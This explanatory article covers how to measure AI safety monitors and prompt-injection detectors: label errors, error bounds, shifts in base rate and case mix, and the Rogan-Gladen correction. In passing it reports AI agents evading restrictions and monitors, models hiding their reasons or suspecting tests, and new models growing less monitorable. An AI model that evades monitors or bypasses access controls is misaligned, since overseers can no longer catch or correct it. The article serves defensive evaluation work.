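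The absence of top-level flags is also hard to interpret without knowing the monitor's sensitivity. Let b be the share of sessions that deserve a top-level flag, and s the share of those that get one. Each session then has a probability of b × s of getting a correct top-level flag. If the monitor raises no such flags in n independent sessions, the rule of three limits b × s to about 3/n, so:

b ≤ 3 / (n × s)

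This limit still holds if the tool raises false alarms, because they only make a count of zero less likely. The next table applies the formula to an illustrative 20 million sessions.

| Sensitivity to top-level incidents | Highest true rate consistent with no flags |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 per million sessions |
| 50% | 0.3 per million |
| 10% | 1.5 per million |
| 1% | 15 per million |
| Unknown, possibly zero | no limit |

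If s could be zero, the formula sets no limit on b, however many sessions the company monitors. OpenAI has some evidence about sensitivity, because its latest monitor had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. But the company said that this test is easier for the monitor than real use in several respects, and that it would still need more targeted tests to measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic with confidence. The company can therefore report that the monitor found no scheming at the highest level, but the count alone doesn't show how rare scheming is.

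### When reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers can label every case and still get some of them wrong. Suppose a test has 1,000 sessions, of which 50 are bad and 950 are harmless, and a perfect monitor flags exactly the 50 bad ones. The reviewers label all 50 correctly but mislabel 2% of the harmless sessions, or 19, as bad. The monitor flagged only 50 of the 69 sessions labelled bad, so its sensitivity appears to be 72%.

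Label errors distort measured sensitivity more when bad sessions are rare. With 500 bad sessions in the test, the same reviewers would create only 10 wrong labels, and the perfect monitor would appear 98% sensitive. With five bad sessions, it would appear about 20% sensitive.

Label errors can also make a monitor look better than it is. A monitor that makes the same mistakes as the reviewers would flag all 69 sessions and get a perfect score, even though 19 of its flags are false alarms. This is a particular risk when developers use language models both to monitor and to label. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an agent's command to read a project's version history, which contained the answer to the agent's task. The model called the command "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after it was given a report that described the exploit.

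Experts should re-examine the cases on which the monitor and the reviewers disagree, along with a random sample of the cases on which they agree. Checking only the disagreements would be enough to correct the results for the perfect monitor in the example, because all 19 wrong labels are disagreements. If a monitor shares the reviewers' mistakes, however, those mistakes appear as agreements, and the experts would never see them.

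### Bounds for an imperfect reference

A developer who knows how often the reviewers are wrong can still use the test results to put bounds on the monitor's true performance. Obradović derives the narrowest possible bounds for medical tests, without assuming that a test and its reference make mistakes independently.

In the example of the 1,000 sessions, the developer sees 69 sessions labelled bad, 50 of which the monitor flagged. The developer also knows that the reviewers catch every bad session but mislabel 2% of harmless ones, so there must be 50 bad sessions and 19 wrong labels. The developer doesn't know which labels are wrong. If the monitor flagged none of the 19 mislabelled sessions, it caught all 50 bad ones. If it flagged all 19, it caught only 31 of the 50 bad sessions, or 62%. The true sensitivity is therefore between 62% and 100%.

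The monitor's specificity depends on the same unknown. It is 100% in the best case and 98% in the worst, where the monitor raised 19 false alarms. Obradović shows that the two measures vary together, so a report that gives a separate range for each will include combinations that are inconsistent with the data.

When the reference answers contain errors, a test's apparent accuracy can fall outside the range of possible true values. Obradović applied the method to a study of the BinaxNOW rapid test for COVID-19, which used a laboratory PCR test as its reference. Of 460 people with recent symptoms, 117 tested positive by PCR, and the rapid test detected 99 of them, an apparent sensitivity of 85%. But PCR misses some infections. If it detects 90% of them and never gives a false positive, 130 people were infected. The rapid test detected the 99 and at most five more, because only five people tested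 positive on it but negative by PCR. Its true sensitivity was therefore between 76% and 80%, before allowing for sampling error.

A monitor can also be better than the reference. In another of Obradović's examples, the reference has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the new test agrees with it on 90% of cases, half of them positive and half negative. The new test's sensitivity and specificity could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. If the new test is more likely than not to repeat the reference's mistakes, the upper limit falls to 90%.

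The bounds are only as reliable as the estimate of the reviewers' error rate. Obradović's method accepts a range for this rate, but a wide range can make the result useless. If the developer knows only that the reviewers mislabel between 0% and 5% of harmless sessions, the monitor's sensitivity could be anything from 5% to 100%. At 5%, only 20 of the 69 labels would be correct, and 49 of the monitor's 50 flags might be false alarms. Experts could narrow the range by relabelling a random sample with more time and evidence, but only if they can reliably recognise the correct answer.

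### Why deception is hard to label

Even experts may be unable to label some kinds of misconduct confidently. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack clear examples of strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve some outcome. A false statement isn't enough to show deception, because the model may be mistaken. Someone who labels the statement has to judge what the model believed and what it was trying to do.

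Misleading behaviour can be a learned habit instead of a plan. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which fooled the monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. The model may have been hiding its reasons deliberately, or it may only have learned to describe some nationalities harshly. Smith and colleagues expect that it was only a habit but say that only further investigation could settle the question.

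Role-play creates similar doubts. One prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has a chance to hide a security incident from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. MASK would count this as dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction on request. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. The question may have made the model suspicious, so its answers are only weak evidence about what it believed during the original exchange.

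Researchers often label a statement as a lie if the model says the opposite in another context. This label can be wrong, because a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and had great difficulty making it abandon the claim. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, Gemini nearly always returned to its real identity when they told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably gave Gemini a false belief, in which case its claim to be Qwen was not a lie.

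Suppose a test contains 100 transcripts labelled deceptive, of which 40 are really role-play. A monitor that flags only the 60 genuine cases would appear to have a sensitivity of 60%. Obradović's bounds can't correct this figure, because nobody knows how many labels are wrong.

Smith and colleagues consider five remedies:

- **Looking for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent.** These are easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts.
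- **Using the chain of thought to label cases.** A written plan to deceive is usually clear evidence in current models. But this approach labels all unwritten deception as honest, so the test can't show whether a monitor would catch it.
- **Training a belief into a model, so that contradicting it is a lie.** Researchers must then check whether the model really holds the belief, which is the original problem again. Implausible beliefs are less likely to take hold.
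- **Studying agents at work.** Actions can contradict an agent's words and so reveal what it believes, but complex tasks also allow more innocent explanations.
- **Hoping that monitors trained on simple deception also detect the strategic kind.** They may do so, but nobody can confirm it without reliable examples of strategic deception.

Smith and colleagues don't think the problem is insurmountable. They see promise in studying agents, building tests that rule out role-play, and learning how far a model's beliefs persist from one context to another. They also suggest that developers could specify observable behaviour for a monitor to detect, which would be useful even if the behaviour doesn't prove strategic deception. For example, in one of the OpenAI incidents that IT Brief UK describes, a coding agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried to get around the restriction by obscuring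 suspicious content and building it in small steps. Reviewers can confirm this from the session log without deciding whether the agent was scheming. A developer could use the reviewers' labels to measure how well a monitor detects attempts to bypass restrictions, but not how well it detects scheming.

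## Do error rates measured on test data hold in deployment?

Sensitivity and the false positive rate describe how a monitor performed on test cases. Deployment data can have a different base rate or a different mix of easy and hard cases, and the people or models being monitored may have adapted to the monitor.

A change in the base rate alone is the easiest to handle, because both error rates stay the same. The company can put the new base rate into the precision formula without running a new test.

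A change in the mix of cases alters the error rates themselves. Take the session monitor from the first section, which has a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose 95% of harmless sessions are routine office work, of which the monitor wrongly flags 0.5%, and 5% are security work, of which it wrongly flags 10.5%. The overall false positive rate is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1%

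If security work grows to 20% of harmless sessions, the false positive rate rises to 2.5% and precision falls from 8.3% to 3.5%, even though the monitor performs the same as before on each kind of session. Sensitivity is likewise an average over different kinds of misconduct. A company that knows the rate for each kind of session can recalculate the average for its own mix, but a test report that gives only the overall rate doesn't allow this.

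If attackers adapt by learning what a monitor looks for and avoiding it, the monitor's error rates change within each kind of case. The old test results then no longer apply, however the company weights them.

An operator who sees only the number of flags may not be able to tell what has changed. In the example, the growth in security work raises flags per 100,000 sessions from 1,089 to about 2,590. The same increase would occur if the mix stayed constant and bad sessions rose from 100 to nearly 1,800.

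### Test sets full of attacks

Attackers can hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page, an email or anything else that its tools return. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, a 2026 study, measured how changes in the base rate and the mix of cases affect detectors of such attacks. These detectors score the record of an agent's tool calls after the session ends.

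The researchers first audited eleven earlier evaluations of similar detectors. In the test sets that contained both harmful and harmless cases, between 16.5% and 86.3% of cases were attacks or other anomalies. No evaluation varied this share to show what would happen if attacks were rarer. Six did not test on a second benchmark or source of data, and the other five did so only in part. Only one included attackers who adapt to the detector. The researchers found the eleven through targeted searches, so they may have missed others.

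The researchers then tested their own detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions covering email, banking, web, coding and medicine. One detector, a simple statistical model called a logistic regression, used counts of the tools an agent called and ten features of its behaviour, such as session length. They set its threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data.

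This detector had an AUROC of 0.879. It flagged 77.1% of the attacks in the test set and 19.2% of the harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions are attacks, a company that ran it on 1,000 sessions would get about 200 alerts, of which about 15 would be real, a precision of 7.6%. Attacks make up a larger share of the audited test sets, where the same error rates would give a precision of 44% to 96%.

AgentDrift also includes harmless sessions that resemble attacks, and the detector wrongly flagged these more than three times as often as ordinary harmless ones.

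| Harmless sessions in the test | False positive rate | Precision when 2% of sessions are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 11.8% | 0.117 |
| 27% resemble attacks | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| All resemble attacks | 38.7% | 0.039 |

The fall in precision from 0.117 to 0.039 is about what would result if the share of attacks dropped from 2% to 0.6%. A vendor can therefore triple a detector's measured precision by testing it on easier harmless cases, without changing the detector or the share of attacks.

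### When agents get new tools

Companies often give their agents new tools, which a detector may not have been trained on. To measure the effect, the researchers hid the names of some or all of the tools in the test sessions. They compared the logistic regression with a simpler version that ignored tool names and with a neural network that used the sequence of tool calls.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, all tools unknown | False positive rate, all known | False positive rate, all unknown |
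|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The detector that performed best with familiar tools performed worst with unfamiliar ones. The rankings crossed when the share of tool calls using a known tool was somewhere between 78% and 48%. At 48%, the detector that counted tools had no measurable advantage over the one that ignored them.

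The logistic regression failed because, when it recognised no tools, it treated the missing information as a count of zero for every tool. Such all-zero counts were very unusual in the training data. In a related test, they added the same amount to every session's score and made the model's estimated odds of an attack five to seven times as high as an average set of tool counts would. An equal addition doesn't change which sessions score highest, but it pushes many harmless ones over the threshold. The ranking also got worse, because it now depended only on the behavioural features, whose weights were fitted to work in combination with the tool counts.

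Developers can fix much of this. When the researchers randomly hid 20% of the tool names during training, the neural network's false positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%, however many tools were unknown, and it performed as well as before on familiar tools. Its AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794 when all the tools were unknown.

New tasks hurt detection much less than new tools did. The researchers found no clear change in AUROC when they tested the detectors on tasks that were absent from training but used the same tools.

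### Thresholds that stop working

In a harder test, the researchers trained detectors on four of AgentDrift's fields and tested them on the fifth, where all the tools were new. The logistic regression wrongly flagged between 50% and 72% of harmless sessions, depending on which field was used for testing.

Another detector converted each step, including the tool's name, into a numerical representation of its meaning, so it could partly interpret new tools. Its AUROC was at least 0.904 in every field, but its threshold still didn't produce the original error rates. In medicine, coding and web sessions, its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%. It flagged only 35% of attacks in banking and 62% in email, compared with 80% in the original test. A user therefore can't assume that a threshold will flag too much, or too little, in a new field.

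Operators can adjust a threshold without labels by choosing one that flags the same share of sessions as before. The researchers tried this with 200 unlabelled sessions from each new field. The adjustment reduced the logistic regression's average false positive rate to between 22% and 31%. But when they assumed that 2% of sessions were attacks, the neural network's sensitivity fell to between 12% and 27%. The adjustment keeps the reviewers' workload steady but can't make the detector better at telling attacks from harmless sessions.

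### Moving to a second benchmark

The researchers also tested detectors trained on AgentDrift against AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded sessions from five AI models. None ranked hijacked sessions above harmless ones better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The logistic regression detector flagged 22.4% of the harmless sessions and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. Detectors of the same designs reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo's attacks were detectable.

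One detector that read the full text of each session had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift and wrongly flagged none of 825 harmless sessions. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.52, and it flagged nothing at its original threshold. It had learned quirks of AgentDrift's text. For example, the term "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless sessions in the training data but in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. By the rule of three, zero errors in 825 cases implies a false positive rate below 0.4%, but that bound applies only to sessions like those in the test.

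Meta's AlignmentCheck did transfer. It asks a language model whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request, and the researchers did not train it on either benchmark. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.930 with the open model Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. But if attacks were rare, most alerts from its built-in rule for flagging a session would still be false.

| Model behind AlignmentCheck | Benchmark | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision when 2% of sessions are attacks |
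|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 |

Sensitivity was similar in all four tests, but with Claude the false positive rate was eight times as high on AgentDrift as on AgentDojo. The best precision is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.59, partly because AgentDojo provided only 392 harmless sessions.

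The study has other limits. One language model wrote all of AgentDrift, and its five fields share no tools, which is an extreme version of what a company is likely to face. When the researchers held out groups of tasks within AgentDojo, the reversal between the two logistic regressions did not appear consistently. They tested transfer in only one direction between one pair of benchmarks, which differ in so many ways that it is unclear which difference caused the failure.

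AlignmentCheck's results may overstate its performance, because Meta had evaluated the tool's prompt on AgentDojo. The researchers built or reimplemented the other detectors, so the results don't show how the published detectors in the audit would perform. None of the attackers adapted their attacks to the detectors.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals had similar trouble with software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, built its first sepsis model on data from three health systems and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for the same model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations,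 and only 12% of those alerts were correct.

The gap reflected differences in measurement as well as in patients. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded alerts that came after treatment had begun. Epic responded that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses, as Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts but missed even more cases.

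In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model at four health systems that had each adjusted it to their own data. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's figure of 0.83 to 0.86 and better than the first version's at every site. But the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale. At those thresholds, the false positive rate varied from 4% to 17% and precision from 13% to 26%. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins during a hospital stay, and among the complex patients at specialist centres.

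Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, show how much the mix of patients can matter even with a single threshold. They tested the second version, without local adjustment, at three hospitals in the Boston area.

| Age of patients | Base rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
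| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35.2% | 0.8% | 22.9% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 58.9% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67.1% | 32.2% | 13.7% |
| All | 3.3% | 62.0% | 12.4% | 14.5% |

Sepsis was ten times as common among the oldest patients as among the youngest, yet precision was lower for them because the false positive rate was 40 times as high. A hospital that applied the precision formula to a higher base rate using only the overall error rates would have expected precision to rise. If 60% of a hospital's patients were over 69, 30% were 34 to 69 and 10% were younger, the overall false positive rate at these rates would be about 22% instead of 12%.

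### When the monitored party adapts

Patients don't try to hide sepsis from the software. An attacker, a student who submits a machine-written essay or an AI agent that pursues a forbidden goal may have a reason to avoid a monitor. Sensitivity measured on people or models that have not adapted is therefore a best case. If 30% of attackers adapt and the monitor catches only 20% of those, its sensitivity falls from 90% to 69%:

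0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%

A developer can measure the first rate in an ordinary test, but usually has to guess both the share of attackers who adapt and the monitor's sensitivity to them, or estimate them by hiring people to attack the system. These attacks can show that a monitor is weak, but if they fail, it may be only because the testers lacked skill or time.

Sensitivity can fall even if nobody changes their behaviour, because closing the accounts a monitor catches leaves a larger share of accounts that it tends to miss. Suppose a provider has 100 abusive accounts, 80 run by careless users and 20 by careful ones. Its monitor has a 95% chance of catching each careless user and a 10% chance of catching each careful one, so its overall sensitivity is 78%. After the provider closes the accounts it catches, about 4 careless and 18 careful users remain, and the monitor's sensitivity to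 them is only about 25%.

Adaptation can also raise or lower the false positive rate. Honest students who learn which habits lead to accusations may change how they write, which would reduce false positives.

The study of hijacked agents suggests how fragile detectors can be. Several relied partly on a surface feature of the sessions that an attacker can control. When the researchers changed that feature in the attacked sessions, the logistic regression's sensitivity fell from 77% to 3% and the neural network's from 68% to zero. They did not test whether the altered attacks would still work. On AgentDojo, the same change slightly increased the logistic regression's sensitivity.

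AI models may also recognise when they are being tested. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of how often six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation. Depending on the model, this happened in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test, compared with 5% to 24% of the sessions studied from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A model that suspects a test may not behave differently, but if it does, the misconduct that developers collect in tests may be easier or harder to detect than misconduct in real use.

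### From one model to the next

A monitor's sensitivity can also change when a company replaces the model being monitored. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company measures monitorability by the sensitivity of monitors that read a model's reasoning, its actions or both, and the decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability was substantial. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that monitors that read both reasoning and actions, as OpenAI's own system does, also performed significantly worse at most output lengths.

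OpenAI says that its concerns come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra breaks safety and security rules less often than Sol. The company also expects monitors to recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the model's reasoning. The results therefore don't show that monitors miss more misconduct in ordinary use, but they do mean that evaluators can't assume a monitor's sensitivity on Sol will hold for Astra.

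This matters when a company uses a monitor to compare two models. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks in a simulation, and its monitor raised 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. If the monitor was equally sensitive to both, Astra misbehaved less than half as often. But the counts would be the same if the models misbehaved equally often and the monitor's sensitivity was 80% for Sol and 37% for Astra. OpenAI's results contain no evidence of a drop that large on these tasks, and many of the serious cases involved visible actions, such as bypassing access controls. Reviewers could settle this by checking a sample of unflagged sessions from each model.

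Another measure, how often a model can follow instructions to alter its own chain of thought, changed even faster. OpenAI tests this because developers have less reason to trust reasoning that a model can shape at will. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time with long chains of thought, which OpenAI considered encouraging. Six months later, OpenAI published success rates on shorter chains of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. These three rates can be compared with each other, but not directly with the March figure, because control is harder over longer chains.

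OpenAI says that if similar declines continue, it could soon have much less confidence that its monitors can detect many kinds of misconduct. It is trying to reverse the trend and is studying monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at avoiding chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to an OpenAI finding that the blogger Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

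Error rates can also change when the monitor or its input changes. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of the sessions with violations when it saw only the log of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Exame notes that OpenAI published neither the number of sessions nor an explanation for the drop in detection. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Other researchers have found cases where reading the reasoning helps a monitor. Because sensitivity can rise or fall, a developer who adds the reasoning to a monitor's input needs to measure both error rates again.

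## How can a count of flags be turned into an incident rate?

A company that monitors its agents usually wants to know how many sessions were bad. The number of flagged sessions differs from this because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If the company knows the monitor's error rates, it can correct for both with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening.

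### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let p be the flag rate, b the true incident rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. As in the precision formula, the flag rate is:

p = b × s + (1 − b) × f

Solving for b gives:

b = (p − f) / (s − f)

Since f is one minus the specificity, this is the same as:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a monitor with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% flags 300 of 10,000 sessions. The corrected rate is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or 1.3%. That is about 128 bad sessions, of which the monitor flagged 103. The other 197 flags were false alarms, so the raw flag rate of 3% is more than twice the corrected rate.

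Corrections this large also occur in practice. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of 2,977 UK police incident logs, a language model found some evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of incidents. The researchers estimated the model's mistakes from human reviews and simulated their effect, which reduced the figure to 5.0% (interval 3.7% to 6.5%).

The formula fails if the sensitivity equals the false positive rate, because the denominator is then zero. A monitor that flags 10% of bad sessions and 10% of harmless ones has a flag rate of 10% whatever the incident rate. The error rates must also apply to the same threshold, unit and kind of traffic as the flag count. A false positive rate per call can't be used to correct a count of flagged episodes. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026)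 suggests that the biggest obstacle to using the correction may be a lack of suitable information about sensitivity and specificity.

### Why specificity matters most

When incidents are rare, nearly all sessions are harmless, so a small error in the false positive rate applies to almost every session. In the example, a one-point error in specificity changes the corrected rate by about 1.3 percentage points, which is as large as the estimate itself, while a one-point error in sensitivity changes it by less than 0.02 points.

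Suppose the 98% specificity comes from a test with 10 false alarms in 500 harmless sessions, and the 80% sensitivity from 80 detections in 100 bad ones. The next table varies one input at a time across its Wilson interval.

| Input | Evidence | 95% interval | Corrected incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 300 of 10,000 | 2.7% to 3.4% | 0.9% to 1.7% |
| Sensitivity | 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 1.2% to 1.4% |
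| False positive rate | 10 of 500 | 1.1% to 3.6% | 0% to 2.4% |

At a false positive rate of 3.6%, false alarms alone would produce more than 300 flags, so there may have been no incidents at all. Monitoring more sessions would narrow only the range in the first row. If the company instead tested 5,000 harmless sessions and found 100 false alarms, the range in the last row would shrink to 0.7%–1.7%.

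A large error in sensitivity still matters. If the monitor catches only 20% of real incidents instead of 80%, the corrected rate rises from 1.3% to 5.6%.

Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain that the company writes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity acceptable. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate internally and applies the Rogan-Gladen formula once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example of the 300 flags, the false positive rate is two thirds of the measured rate.

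Edwards and colleagues give a medical example in which the correction is almost useless because the specificity is uncertain. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. A separate study had found a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 97%, but the specificity estimate was based on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so a conventional 95% interval would run from about −5% to nearly 10%.

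### An interval that includes calibration error

A useful interval must combine all three sources of uncertainty. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly because it relies on a bell-curve approximation, and that several alternatives treat the error rates as known.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a later method to language models that grade other models' answers. Their target is the share of correct answers, but the mathematics is the same for bad sessions. They estimate the error rates from a calibration set with m₀ harmless cases and m₁ bad ones, and put the estimates into the Rogan-Gladen formula. With n monitored cases, the variance of the result is approximately:

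[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − b)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + b² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

The three terms in the square brackets come from the flag rate, the false positive rate and the sensitivity, which contribute about 7%, 92% and 1% of the variance for the 300 flags. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. Their method gives an interval from 0% to 2.8%.

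*AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, uses a bootstrap that resamples both the new data and the labelled data.

If a developer can choose how many calibration cases of each kind to label, Lee and colleagues recommend a ratio of about:

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √(f / (1 − s))

The developer first labels a small pilot set, such as ten cases of each kind, to get rough error rates. In the example, the rule gives a ratio of about ten harmless sessions to every bad one. With 600 labels, this ratio gives a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for an equal split. The rule is an approximation that works for accurate judges. The exact formula gives 27 harmless sessions per bad one, but using that ratio would reduce the margin by only 0.03 points.

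Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 90%. They ran 10,000 simulations for each of 21 true rates between 0% and 100%, each with 1,000 test cases and 200 calibration cases. The corrected intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few true rates near the point where false positives and false negatives cancel out.

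They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and a random 10% of the human votes served as the calibration set. Over 100 random splits, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

The correction can also add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw win rates ranked the six models correctly in 86% of splits, and the corrected rates in only 46%. When 40% of the votes were used for calibration, the corrected rates ranked them correctly in 75% of splits, and the raw rates in 61%. With Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker judge, the raw rates never gave the right order, while the corrected rates did in 37% of splits.

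### Negative estimates

If the monitor flags only 150 of 10,000 sessions, the corrected rate is (0.015 − 0.02) / 0.78, or −0.6%, which is impossible. The rate is negative because the monitor raised fewer flags than the assumed false positive rate would produce even if every session were harmless.

Chance could explain this, because the true false positive rate may be lower than the 2% measured in the test. The interval from Lee and colleagues' method runs from 0% to 0.8%. The company could therefore report that it found no clear evidence of incidents and that the rate is probably below 0.8%, but it shouldn't report a rate of zero.

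If the monitor flags only 50 sessions, or 0.5%, chance is a much less likely explanation. Even the lowest false positive rate in the Wilson interval, 1.1%, would produce about twice as many flags. Edwards and colleagues point out that such a result can show that the assumed error rates are wrong or don't apply to the new data. The company should find the cause before it publishes an estimate.

Software can hide this warning by replacing negative values with zero. The code that Lee and colleagues published does this to both the estimate and the ends of its interval. For the 50 flags, it would return an estimate of 0% with an interval from 0% to 0%, which looks like certainty. Analysts should therefore keep the uncorrected flag rate and the negative value alongside the published figure. They also need the negative values when averaging over several months, because replacing them with zero would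 make the average too high.

### When to label sessions directly

Reviewers who can label calibration cases could instead label a random sample of real sessions and count the bad ones. If they found 8 bad sessions in 600, the Wilson interval for the incident rate would be 0.7% to 2.6%. This interval excludes zero and is narrower than the 0% to 2.8% that the company got from 10,000 monitored sessions and 600 calibration labels.

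Lee and colleagues worked out when the monitor is worth using. They compared the two approaches assuming the same large number of randomly drawn labels and unlimited monitored traffic. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula gives the following ranges.

| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which the corrected monitor is more precise |
|---|---|
| 85% | none |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
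| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% to 99.9% |

A monitor has to be more accurate when incidents are rarer. At the example's incident rate and sensitivity, the false positive rate would have to be below about 0.6%, not 2%. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough to beat direct labelling, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

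This comparison covers a single estimate. A company that needs a new figure every month can reuse its calibration labels as long as the error rates stay the same, while direct labelling requires a new sample each month.

### Bayesian estimates and the Santa Clara study

A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution, called a prior, for each unknown quantity and updates it with the data. The analyst can restrict the incident rate to values between 0% and 100%, so negative estimates can't occur.

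*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) uses this approach to re-examine a disputed COVID-19 study. In April 2020, a Stanford team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 tested positive. After adjusting for demographics, the team estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of the county had been infected, which was 50 to 85 times the number of reported cases. This implied a far lower death rate among infected people than other estimates did.

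The specificity estimate came from tests of 401 people known to be uninfected, two of whom tested positive. The Wilson interval for the false positive rate extends to 1.8%. At that rate, 3,330 tests would produce about 60 false positives, so all 50 positive results could have been false.

In their simplest model, Gelman and Carpenter gave every value of the infection rate, sensitivity and specificity equal prior probability. They then allowed the error rates to differ between studies, using data from 13 studies of specificity and three of sensitivity that the Stanford team had added. This model needs a prior for how much the error rates vary.

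| Analysis | 95% interval for the infection rate |
|---|---|
| Stanford team's first report | 2.5% to 4.2% |
| Same error rates everywhere, but uncertain | 0% to 1.8% |
| Error rates vary between studies, weak prior | 0% to 16% |
| Error rates vary between studies, stronger prior | 0.1% to 2.1% |

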